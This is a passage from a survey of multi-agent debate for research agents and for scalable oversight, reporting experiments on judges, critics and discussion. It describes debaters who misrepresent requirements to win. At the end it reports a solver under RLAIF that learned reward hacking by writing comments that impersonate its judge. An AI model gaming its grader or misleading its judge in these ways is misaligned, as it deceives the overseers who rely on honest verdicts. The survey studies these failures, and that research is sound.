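2. An aggregator reads the agents' responses and writes a combined answer with an explanation. It acts as a judge that can keep several answers and drop others.
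3. Each agent reads the aggregator's answer and explanation, and keeps or revises its own response.
4. The process repeats for up to three rounds, or stops early if no agent changes its answer.

MADAM-RAG reads the documents separately, which should keep an answer from being overlooked when only one document supports it and several support another. Unlike some other debate systems, it doesn't search again between rounds.

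The table compares it with putting all the documents in one prompt and with Astute RAG. Astute RAG groups documents that agree, compares them with the model's own knowledge, and answers from the most reliable group. FaithEval questions have one correct answer and come with contradictory documents, while AmbigDocs questions are ambiguous but come without false documents. The figures are percentages of questions answered fully correctly.

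| Model | Method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | One prompt | 27.3 | 54.2 | 32.6 |
| | Astute RAG | 37.1 | 46.8 | 31.8 |
| | MADAM-RAG | 43.1 | 58.2 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | One prompt | 38.5 | 41.2 | 20.6 |
| | Astute RAG | 44.6 | 39.8 | 20.8 |
| | MADAM-RAG | 57.7 | 52.7 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | One prompt | 21.0 | 51.5 | 25.0 |
| | Astute RAG | 34.0 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
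| | MADAM-RAG | 38.5 | 63.0 | 28.0 |

MADAM-RAG scored highest in every comparison. Its advantage over a single prompt was 16 to 19 points on FaithEval but only 2 to 6 on RAMDocs. For Llama 3.3, the RAMDocs gain is nine questions out of 500. False documents can also lower scores. GPT-4o-mini scored 31.0 on FaithEval with no documents, ten points higher than with all of them in one prompt.

Most of the gain on FaithEval seems to come from reading the documents separately and then judging the results, rather than from discussion between the agents. For Llama 3.3, the later rounds of discussion added 5.3 of the 15.8 points that MADAM-RAG gained over a single prompt. Using the aggregator raised the score by 19 points compared with joining the agents' answers together, which would leave the false ones in.

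Wang and colleagues also ran two tests on 200 RAMDocs questions each, using Llama 3.3. In the first, every document was accurate, and one correct answer had a single supporting document while the other had one to three. As the imbalance grew, the single prompt's score fell by up to 8%, because the model increasingly left out the answer with less support. MADAM-RAG's score fell less.

In the second test, two correct answers had one document each, while a false answer had up to three. The performance of the single prompt and Astute RAG fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG also got worse but remained the best of the three. Reading documents separately can protect an answer that has little support, but an agent that sees only a false document has no reason to doubt it.

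*X-MADAM-RAG* (2026), a follow-up, raises doubts about how well the approach works on less tidy material. The researchers adapted the method to conflicts between Chinese and English documents, and at first it outperformed a single prompt. But simple hand-written rules got a perfect score on the same test, which showed that the documents followed a predictable template. Once the researchers removed the obvious cues, the method did worse than a single prompt.

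The best RAMDocs score is 34.4%, but the strict scoring understates how often the systems' individual answers are right. About two thirds of the answers that MADAM-RAG gave with Llama 3.3 were correct. Current models would probably score higher. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) uses RAMDocs with newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it tests a method for locating and repairing conflicts, so its results don't replace the 34.4% figure. A perfect score may be impossible for any judge that sees only the documents, because when someone has changed a single name in an otherwise genuine page, the text may contain no sign of which version is true.

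## Does it help if the agents argue before the verdict?

Arguing before the verdict helps mainly when it gives the judge evidence or reasoning it would otherwise lack. In Wu and Cardie's tests, the judge scored lower when the agents argued first than when it just read their trajectories. Systems that let the agents search again during the argument do better, but most of their gain seems to come from having different sources. When agents discuss a question without a judge, they often do no better than a majority vote over the same number of independent attempts.

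### Adding a debate to Reasoning Court

Wu and Cardie inserted a debate between the searches and the verdict. Each agent wrote an argument for its own answer, quoting direct evidence from its trajectory if it had any and otherwise explaining how indirect evidence led to the answer. The prompt forbade invented quotations. The judge then picked an answer. These are the exact-match scores for GPT-4o-mini:

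| Set-up | FEVER | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no judge | 70.0% | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| Agents argue, then the judge decides | 68.8% | 39.8% | 32.8% |
| Judge reads the trajectories, no debate | 74.0% | 42.2% | 36.0% |

Wu and Cardie's explanation is that the debaters can't offer evidence beyond what they have already retrieved, so their arguments can only add noise. Their test of debate without search is consistent with this. On MuSiQue, two agents that argued from memory before a judge scored 7.6%, slightly below the 8.6% of a single model reasoning step by step.

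The debate also requires more model calls. Without it, the system averages 8.8 calls per HotpotQA question, and even one argument from each agent adds two.

This is one experiment with one small, old model, and the debate was weak. Wu and Cardie print only one debater prompt, which asks an agent to defend its own answer. It doesn't ask for a reply to the other agent, so the debate may have had no rebuttals.

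Another problem with the comparison is that the judge in the debate version may not have been allowed to write its own answer, since Wu and Cardie describe it as selecting one. On HotpotQA, this restriction could account for 2.0 points of the 2.4-point gap.

On FEVER, the agents in both the debate and answers-only versions seem to have used the original ReAct prompt. If so, the debate's 68.8% should be compared with the judge's 65.6% under that prompt, and the debate did better. The results on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, where the agents had only one prompt, are therefore better evidence against the debate.

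### Letting the agents search again

If the trouble is that debaters have no new evidence, an obvious remedy is to let them look for some. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-MAD*, built a fact-checking system in which two agents search in every round:

1. One agent searches a fixed collection of Wikipedia articles, and the other searches the live web. Each gets the three most relevant documents.
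2. Each agent gives one of the three FEVER verdicts on the claim.
3. In later rounds, each agent reads the other's last answer, may write a new search query, and answers again.
4. After every round, a model scores both answers. Faithfulness is the share of statements in the answer that the retrieved documents support. Relevance measures whether the answer addresses the claim, by generating questions that the answer could be a reply to and comparing them with the original.
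5. If the agents agree and both answers score well enough, the system returns their answer. Otherwise, after three rounds, a judge reads the whole debate and the average scores, and decides.

This mixes the two kinds of debate. The agents are instructed to reach a consensus, and the judge intervenes only if they fail.

A new query can find evidence that an earlier one missed. For a claim about who owned the newspaper *Trinidad and Tobago Guardian*, a search for its "ownership history" returned only part of the answer. A later query about how its publisher was related to the company ANSA McAL returned the full chain of ownership.

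With GPT-4o-mini, Tool-MAD scored between 62.0% and 77.5% on four fact-checking datasets, 1.0 to 5.5 points more than MADKE, an earlier system that fetches its documents once, before the debate begins. Each test used only 200 claims, which gives a margin of error of about six points either way, so the advantage on any single dataset could be chance. With Llama 3.3 70B the lead was much larger, up to 35.5 points, but there MADKE scored 20 points below Llama with no tools, which suggests that MADKE wasn't working properly.

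Jeong and colleagues also varied which tools the agents had:

| The two agents' tools | FEVER | FEVEROUS | FAVIQ | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 45.0% |
| Both search Wikipedia | 67.5% | 60.5% | 68.5% | 56.5% |
| Both search the web | 67.0% | 60.5% | 68.5% | 55.5% |
| One of each | 73.0% | 71.5% | 77.5% | 62.0% |

Giving the agents different tools added 5.5 to 11 points over the better of the two same-tool pairs. Rewriting the queries added at most 2.5 points and made no difference on FAVIQ. The same-tool pairs could search again in every round but still scored below MADKE on all four datasets. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the second source. Jeong and colleagues didn't compare MADKE with a single agent that had both tools, so it's unclear how much of the gain depends on debate.

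Using the faithfulness and relevance scores to decide when to continue added up to 4.5 points. Correct answers had higher scores on average, so the scores are useful to a judge, but an agent can also score well on faithfulness by accurately reporting a false page. Newer evidence can also cause an answer to be marked wrong. For a claim about a police chief in Fort Myers, the web agent found that the chief had recently died and leaned towards "refutes", while the answer key still had "supports".

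A claim that goes through all three rounds needs at least 13 model calls (two for each agent in each round, plus one for the judge). Computing the scores takes more calls. On FEVER, accuracy rose until the third round and dipped slightly in the fourth.

### Arguing about whether the evidence is sufficient

*Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Debate-Augmented RAG, a system that splits the argument into two stages, each with its own judge. RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) means answering from retrieved documents.

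The agents first argue about the search. One says the current queries and results are sufficient, while a challenger argues for changing or adding queries. A judge decides between them, and this repeats until the queries stop changing, for at most three rounds.

In the other dispute, which is about the answer, one agent starts from the retrieved documents and its opponent starts from memory alone. They read each other's answers and revise their own, and after three rounds a judge picks one. Hu and colleagues gave the agents unequal information because two agents with the same documents might both accept a misleading passage.

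They tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on 500 questions from each of six datasets. The table shows exact-match scores for four of them, two with mostly single-fact questions and two with multi-step questions.

| Set-up | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search once, then answer | 38.2% | 60.8% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Dispute about the search only | 38.2% | 57.2% | 16.0% | 28.2% |
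| Dispute about the answer only | 34.4% | 60.4% | 26.0% | 30.2% |
| Both disputes | 36.8% | 60.8% | 28.8% | 30.8% |
| Both disputes, all agents see the documents | 35.2% | 57.4% | 22.0% | 30.0% |

The full system gained 14.0 and 5.0 points on the multi-step datasets and nothing on the simpler ones. Most of the gain came from having the agents argue about the answer. Arguing about the search usually changed little, since it ended with an average of only 1.17 queries per question even on the multi-step datasets.

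Giving the documents to only some of the agents seems to help. When all of them had the documents, the score on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell by 6.8 points. The agent that answers from memory is most useful when the search has failed. For 338 of the 500 questions from that dataset, the retrieved documents didn't contain the right answer. Having the agents argue raised accuracy on these questions from 7.1% to 19.2%.

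But further rounds of argument helped only slightly on one dataset and hurt on the other. In the opening round, neither agent has seen the other's answer, so a judge who decides then is choosing between two independent answers. Stopping after that round scored 27.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, one point below three rounds, and 33.4% on HotpotQA, which was better than three rounds. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to "problem drift", where continued debate introduces complications and moves away from the question.

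Choosing between two answers can't explain the whole gain either. With no dispute about the answer, the system scored 16.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and the model answering from memory scored 8.6%. Even a perfect judge choosing between two such answers could reach only 24.6%, the sum of the two scores. So either the debaters gave better answers than these baselines, or the judge improved on both answers. In the printed example, the debaters explain their reasoning before answering, which may account for some of the gain.

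On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the system averaged 10.4 model calls and 2.1 searches per question. Seven of those calls went to the dispute about the answer, so ending it after the opening round would save four.

*MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares searching and arguing more directly. In this system, three agents with roles such as critic and news author check one factual claim at a time. They may search before giving an opinion, they discuss the claim in the next round, and a majority vote decides. Ning and colleagues removed each part and measured F1 on false claims, which balances catching false claims against wrongly flagging true ones.

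| | BingCheck | FacToolQA |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| No discussion | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| No search | 0.57 | 0.48 |

Both parts helped, but removing the search hurt performance about two to three times as much as removing the other part. The sets are small, with 42 and 56 false claims.

One version of the system stopped as soon as all three agents agreed, to save money. It did worse, because when the agents agreed on a wrong answer in the opening round, they had no chance to correct it. In one case where discussion continued, all three had rejected a true statement that certain vaccines contain live but weakened viruses. One agent then judged that it had read the wording too strictly and changed its answer, and the others followed.

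### What happens when agents discuss without a judge?

In discussion-style debate, agents can abandon right answers as well as wrong ones. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared majority votes among three agents before and after two rounds of discussion. Thegents were GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all small and now old models. They answered questions on common sense (CommonsenseQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K) without searching.

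| Three agents | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| All GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| All Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| All Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Discussion lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, which covered all ten combinations of models on all three datasets. Many of the changes were small, and each test used only 100 questions, repeated five times. The largest drop was from 40.0% to 28.0%, for one Llama agent and two Mistral agents on MMLU.

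Agents abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. They were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. When two research agents disagree, neither shares the other's answer, so asking them to settle it between themselves is risky. Telling the agents that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer didn't solve the problem, and in many cases they abandoned right answers even more often.

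*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), by contrast, found that corrections outnumbered harmful changes across 23 small models, and that most happened in the first exchange. Groups of different models overturned 63.7% of their initial wrong majorities, compared with 42.9% for groups of identical models. The balance between corrections and harmful changes evidently depends on the models and the procedure. It also depends on how many answers are right at the start, since a group that starts out mostly right has more opportunities to make harmful changes than helpful ones.

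Ning and colleagues got a less favourable result from mixing models. When their three fact-checkers were models from different developers, they misled each other more often, and scores for false claims fell slightly on all four datasets.

Logic puzzles are useful for testing argument by itself, because each puzzle contains everything needed to solve it. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used puzzles about players who always tell the truth, always lie or may do either. The agents discussed the players one at a time and then voted. The strength of the individual models and the variety in the group mattered most, while the order of discussion and seeing one another's confidence made little difference. Pressure from a majority discouraged agents from correcting mistakes, but successful groups did overturn wrong majorities. Improvement was associated with agents responding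 to whether the reasoning was valid.

More recent models may be less willing to change their answers, at least on matters of opinion. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), groups that included GPT-5.6 models discussed 50 political and social questions. When told to be friendly, the models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies, compared with 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. Yet they ended with the option they had started with in more than 92% of comparisons. This suggests that agents can express sharp disagreement without either reconsidering, but because the questions have no correct answers, it doesn't show whether the same models would resist a bad argument about a fact.

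### Is discussion worth its cost?

When three agents each answer and then discuss for two rounds, they produce nine responses. In a fair comparison, the alternative method also gets nine responses, and most of the advantage of discussion disappears.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* compared discussion with a single attempt and with a majority vote over nine independent attempts by the same model. Discussion beat the single attempt by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on CommonsenseQA. Compared with the majority vote, it made no measurable difference on GSM8K or MMLU and was 2.3 points worse on CommonsenseQA. Discussion also uses more computing than nine independent attempts, because the agents reread a growing transcript in each round.

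Other work has found similar results. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate was only slightly better than voting on average, with many of its wins and losses cancelling out. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared discussion between copies of a model with having each copy review its own answer alone. Both methods did much better than a single attempt, but on a set of hard MMLU questions, reviewing alone matched or beat discussion for all three models. A developer who compares discussion only with a single attempt could therefore mistake a gain from extra thinking for a gain from exchanging arguments.

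*Think More or Read More?* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why discussion may not help. Suppose each of *n* agents has the same fixed token budget and reads a message of *m* tokens from every other agent. Reading uses (*n* − 1) × *m* tokens that the agent could have spent on reasoning. With three agents and 500-token messages, each agent loses 1,000 tokens. If more reasoning never lowers accuracy, independent attempts followed by a vote must do at least as well as discussion, unless the messages let an agent reach a higher accuracy than it ever could by reasoning alone, for example by telling it a fact it doesn't know.

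That exception matters more for research agents than for the agents in most of these studies, which answered from memory or from the question itself. Two research agents may have read different pages, so one can tell the other something that reasoning alone would not reveal. None of these equal-budget comparisons tested that situation. Qian notes that other such comparisons favour discussion at some budgets and independent attempts at others.

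### When does an argument tell the judge something new?

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) states precisely when an argument should change a judge's mind. For a question with two possible answers, the judge starts with some odds based on what it has already read. Each message multiplies those odds by a ratio:

> probability of this message if the first answer is right ÷ probability of this message if the second answer is right

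Both probabilities take into account what the judge already knows. If the ratio is 1, the message carries no information, however well written it is.

In the lighthouse example, suppose the judge has seen only the answers "Norway" and "Sweden". If Agent B then quotes the sentence that gives Brekke's birthplace as Gothenburg, the odds should move strongly towards Sweden, because Agent B is much less likely to find such a sentence if Sweden is wrong. If the judge has already read that sentence in the trajectory, the quotation should not change the odds. Agent A's phrase "a Norwegian architect" fits both answers, so quoting it would barely change the odds in either case.

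This formalizes Wu and Cardie's objection to their own debate, but it describes an ideal judge that never overlooks anything. Real judges, including Lee and colleagues', sometimes misread or ignore a passage they have retrieved. An argument that draws attention to such a passage could help even if it adds no evidence.

In an example from Hu and colleagues, an agent benefited in this way. The question was whom the character Fez marries in *That '70s Show*. The agent with the documents answered Nina, a girlfriend, although it had a document in which he marries Laurie Forman. Its opponent answered from memory with a different wrong name. This disagreement led the agent to recheck its documents, where it found Laurie.

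Arguments can also mislead a real judge, especially if the debaters' goal is to win. Chen and colleagues tested this on the task of deciding whether another model's response contains an error. They compared three kinds of debate between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. The scores are F2 averages over ten runs. F2 ranges from 0 to 100 and gives extra weight to catching errors.

| Method | F2 |
|---|---|
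| GPT-4o-mini alone, the better single model | 81.0 |
| Judged debate, each side tries to win | 62.1 |
| Discussion aimed at consensus | 82.1 |
| Judged debate, both sides try to inform the judge | 83.5 |

Debaters in the competitive version misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims. The best-performing version required debaters to support their points with quotations that software checked, admit weaknesses in their own case and accept good points from the other side. In a separate comparison using the same number of tokens, this method also beat repeated attempts by either model alone.

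The poor result for competitive debate depends heavily on the judge. In a single run with GPT-4o-mini as judge, competitive debate scored 56.4. When the two models swapped roles and Llama judged, it scored 80.2. The cooperative version scored about 86 both times, but it did worse with a weaker partner. When GPT-4o-mini worked with Mistral Small instead of Llama, the pair averaged 79.4, slightly below GPT-4o-mini alone.

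An argument between two research agents is most likely to be worthwhile when the judge can't read the full trajectories, or when the agents have different sources and can search again. It can also help if it points to a specific passage that the judge or the other agent has overlooked. If the judge already has both trajectories and the agents can only restate them, the argument mostly gives the judge more text to read.

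A useful exchange can be short. Most corrections in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* came in the first exchange, and much of MADAM-RAG's gain came before its agents discussed anything. In judged debate, rebuttals add little after a first critique. In the lighthouse case, one message from Agent B containing the Gothenburg sentence would be enough. If neither agent had found that sentence, another search would be more useful than another round of argument.

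## Can a weaker judge use debate to oversee stronger agents?

Debate can help a weaker judge oversee stronger agents, but only under certain conditions. It helps most clearly when the debaters can show the judge genuine evidence that it lacks. When the judge can already see everything, debate helps if a critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checks the critic's claims. On very hard questions, weak judges who read a debate picked the right answer about as often as a coin flip would. None of the experiments below used agents that search for evidence.

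### The original proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. The game works like this:

1. Two agents get a question and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent said the most true and useful things.
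4. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each agent for winning.

The proposal depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, an agent trained to win should learn to tell the truth, because its opponent would expose a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this assumption as a question to test, and expect the answer to depend on the setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two agents debating where someone should go on holiday, with one suggesting Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know everything about both places, because each agent picks its strongest objection and the debate follows a single line of argument until it reaches a claim that the judge can assess.

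Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, gives an idea of how far this could go. Suppose the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If it answers alone, it can solve the problems in the class P. If one agent hands it a solution to check, it can handle the class NP. With two agents, it has to decide whether a statement survives every possible reply:

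> There is a statement *x* such that, for every reply *y*, the judge accepts *x*.

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play lets the judge answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how little work the judge has to do. Suppose an agent gives a false count of the primes below about a million. Its opponent makes it state a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, and the opponent says which. They then split that half in the same way, and after about 20 steps the dispute is over a single number. The judge only has to check the addition and whether that number is prime.

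The argument assumes a judge that is always right about the final, simple claim and is never swayed by confident wording. It also assumes perfect debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) relaxes the second assumption with forms of debate that the side with the correct answer can win using limited computing power. The first assumption is harder to relax for human judges. Irving and colleagues worry that people may reject a sound argument because it contradicts what they already believe. They expect debate to work well if judges are above some threshold of ability, but don't know whether people are. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also asks whether lying is harder than telling the truth when statements are difficult to fact-check.

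Debate also needs evidence that the agents can't fake. If one agent says that a hidden coin landed heads and the other says tails, arguing won't help the judge. In the only experiment for which Irving and colleagues report results, two agents saw a handwritten digit and revealed six of its pixels to a judge. One agent was honest and the other argued for a wrong digit, but neither could lie about a pixel. The judge alone identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When the agents chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% when the dishonest agent didn't have to name its digit in advance and could change its answer during the game.

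### Debating a text the judge can't read

In the first debate experiments with language, people debated and judged reading-comprehension questions. According to Kenton and colleagues (2024), debates of one or two turns didn't clearly improve the judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* later reported better results with skilled human debaters, but not with GPT-4 as the debater.

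Khan and colleagues successfully used debate between language models, which argued about a science-fiction story that only they could read. The debaters and the model judge were all GPT-4-Turbo, which is now very old.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about three fifths of the gap in scores between a judge that knew nothing about the story and one that had read it.

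Debate and consultancy also failed in different ways. When human judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations. In consultancy, it was usually because the judge hadn't managed to get the important quotations out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* likewise reports that consultants often obscured the relevant evidence in the earlier experiments with people.

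Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by having each generate up to 32 versions of an argument and keep the one another model found most convincing. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, because the debater with the right answer benefited more, whereas more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. This is some of the best evidence that lying can be harder than refuting a lie, at least when the dispute is about a short story that both sides can quote.

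Much of the effect comes from the verified quotations. Judges did worse when debaters could argue but not quote, since the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. They did better when debaters could only quote than when debaters could do both, so free argument helped the wrong side more than the right one. Verification wasn't a complete safeguard, since the model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite instructions not to. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings where debaters can offer verified evidence, because without it a debater could invent a different story in which its answer is correct.

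Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks in 2024, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four models as judges. On the three tasks where the source text was hidden from the judge, three of the four judges did better with debate than with consultancy or alone. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did no better with debate than alone. Every judge did best when it read the text itself.

### When the judge can see everything

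In the other six tasks, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge saw the same information as the debaters, so any advantage the debaters had came from greater ability. On the five text-only tasks, GPT-3.5 judged more accurately with debate than alone, while Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. Gemma 7B did worse with debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. Debate still beat consultancy, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time.

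A fairer comparison lets the stronger model choose which answer to defend. On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, it chose correctly 84% of the time. Judges noticed its wrong choices far more often when an opponent argued against them, but the opponent also sometimes talked judges out of correct ones. Correct choices outnumbered wrong ones by about five to one, so an opponent that lowers accuracy by one percentage point on correct choices has to raise it by more than five on wrong ones to keep overall accuracy the same. In these tests, debate's overall accuracy was about the same as consultancy's for the strongest judge and lower for the weaker ones. Debate may still be preferable for training, because a judge that nearly always agrees with the stronger model would also reward its mistakes.

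Elasky and colleagues investigated when an opponent is worth having, using 976 programming problems and 120 abstract grid puzzles. The same stronger model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments. The consultancy version had no critic.

The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, which averages one score for recognising right solutions and another for recognising wrong ones. A judge that accepts everything does badly on this measure, even if most of the solutions are right. The last column of the table, based on a review of transcripts, gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it did some checking of its own.

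| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

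Debate helped the first three pairs and made no measurable difference to the other two. The gain for the first pair shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, mainly because the judge did better in consultancy. For the first three pairs, debate lowered the rate of false positives (wrong solutions that the judge accepts) by 7.3 to 10.0 points but barely changed how often judges rejected right solutions.

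Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. First, the critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the solution. In the two critic-judge pairs that didn't benefit, the critic and judge were about equally good at this. Second, the judge has to treat the criticism as a claim to check. The judges in those two pairs mostly summarised the criticism, and they checked less than they had without a critic.

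A useful criticism gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input that would make the program fail or a grid that broke the proposed rule. Replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't close the gap on code, so the benefit there didn't come simply from extra computing.

Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. For the pairs that benefited from debate, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit from one answer, one criticism and one verdict. Khan and colleagues' model judges also did best after one or two rounds.

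The two conditions are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from only five pairs of models. Both held for three pairs and both failed for the other two, so the experiment can't show whether one would be enough. The judges that benefited scored within three points of the critic, so a developer might do about as well by accepting the critic's verdict. The reason to keep a judge is that a critic might be dishonest, but these critics weren't told to deceive, so the experiment doesn't show how well a judge would guard against one that was.

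### Real disagreements on hard questions

Khan and colleagues' debaters defended answers they were assigned. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested debate on disagreements between models that had reached different answers on their own, as two research agents would. They had pairs of models answer expert-level multiple-choice questions and kept 620 on which exactly one of the two was right. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

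| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Judge answers alone | 19.6% |
| Debate, with each model defending its answer | 49.2% |
| Judge reads each model's separate argument | 57.0% |
| Models try to resolve the disagreement, then the judge decides | 62.1% |
| Always take the better model's answer | 64.6% |

Since one of the two answers was always right, a coin flip would have scored 50%. Debate did no better than that, and did worse than letting each model make its case without replying to the other. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three sets, debate scored between 33% and 44%, so the judges chose the wrong answer more often than the right one. A developer who knew from earlier tests which model was generally better could have beaten every method in the table by always choosing that model's answer, without using a judge.

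The researchers propose asking the models to find the crux of their disagreement, the premise or step that determines the answer. After each exchange, a model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. The models ended up agreeing in at least 96% of cases. GPT-4o-mini then accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the 62.1% mostly measures how often the models persuaded each other of the right answer.

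The method is therefore a kind of discussion in which the judge almost never objects. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest, and warn that the models may agree on a wrong answer. The method helped the weakest judges most. With stronger judges, ordinary debate did about three points better.

### Human judges and model judges

Humans and models may also respond differently to the same debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used 100 pairs of statements about scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement and another for the false one, with no hidden text. Judges answered before and after reading the debate.

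Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while another group's fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The first change is statistically significant, but the percentages imply that the debate group had only 92 people. That group happened to start well below 50%, so some of its rise could come from people guessing again.

Two other groups also read a debate and then discussed it with others. Before the discussions, they had improved by 11 and 4 points, though neither change was significant on its own. The reported percentages imply groups of 127 and 105 people. Combining all three groups gives a rise from about 48% to 59%, a more cautious estimate of debate's effect on people in this study.

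The table shows the results for model judges that had no instructions about what to believe beforehand.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's decline might be due to chance (p = .068), and the model declined by a similar amount after consultancy.

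All the models except Gemma were far more accurate than the people, both before and after the debate, so these results don't show that people are better judges. The models probably knew many of the facts from training, so debate could raise their accuracy only a little and could also lower it. In Khan and colleagues' tests, where no judge could know the story in advance, debate helped both people and models.

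The researchers also told model judges to start from either a correct or a mistaken view of each topic, which lowered their accuracy to around 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 10 points and GPT-4o's by 7, gains similar to those of the human judges, but Claude Sonnet 4's and GPT-5.2's barely changed. The prompt told judges to answer from the assigned view but to revise it if the debate gave good reasons, so a model whose accuracy didn't change may just have been following the first instruction. The title's contrast between humans and models is too simple, because whether debate helps seems to depend on the particular model and what it knows beforehand.

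Human judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. When Khan and colleagues excluded human verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the verdicts remained, and 94% of those were correct. Model judges in the same study were overconfident.

### Debate as a training method

All of these experiments used debate to judge finished answers, but Irving and colleagues wanted to use it to train models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters on questions about hidden stories, and judges became more accurate. The most thorough test so far is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026).

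RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model using another model's verdicts as the reward. The model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of doing the task better, which is called reward hacking. The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the debate version, the same model learned to play both solver and critic. If the judge gave the solver a reward of 0.75, the critic received 0.25.

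Without a critic, the solver's accuracy rose to 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's rewards kept rising. The solver had learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions within the first third of training. The judge's checking also became shallower, and its responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

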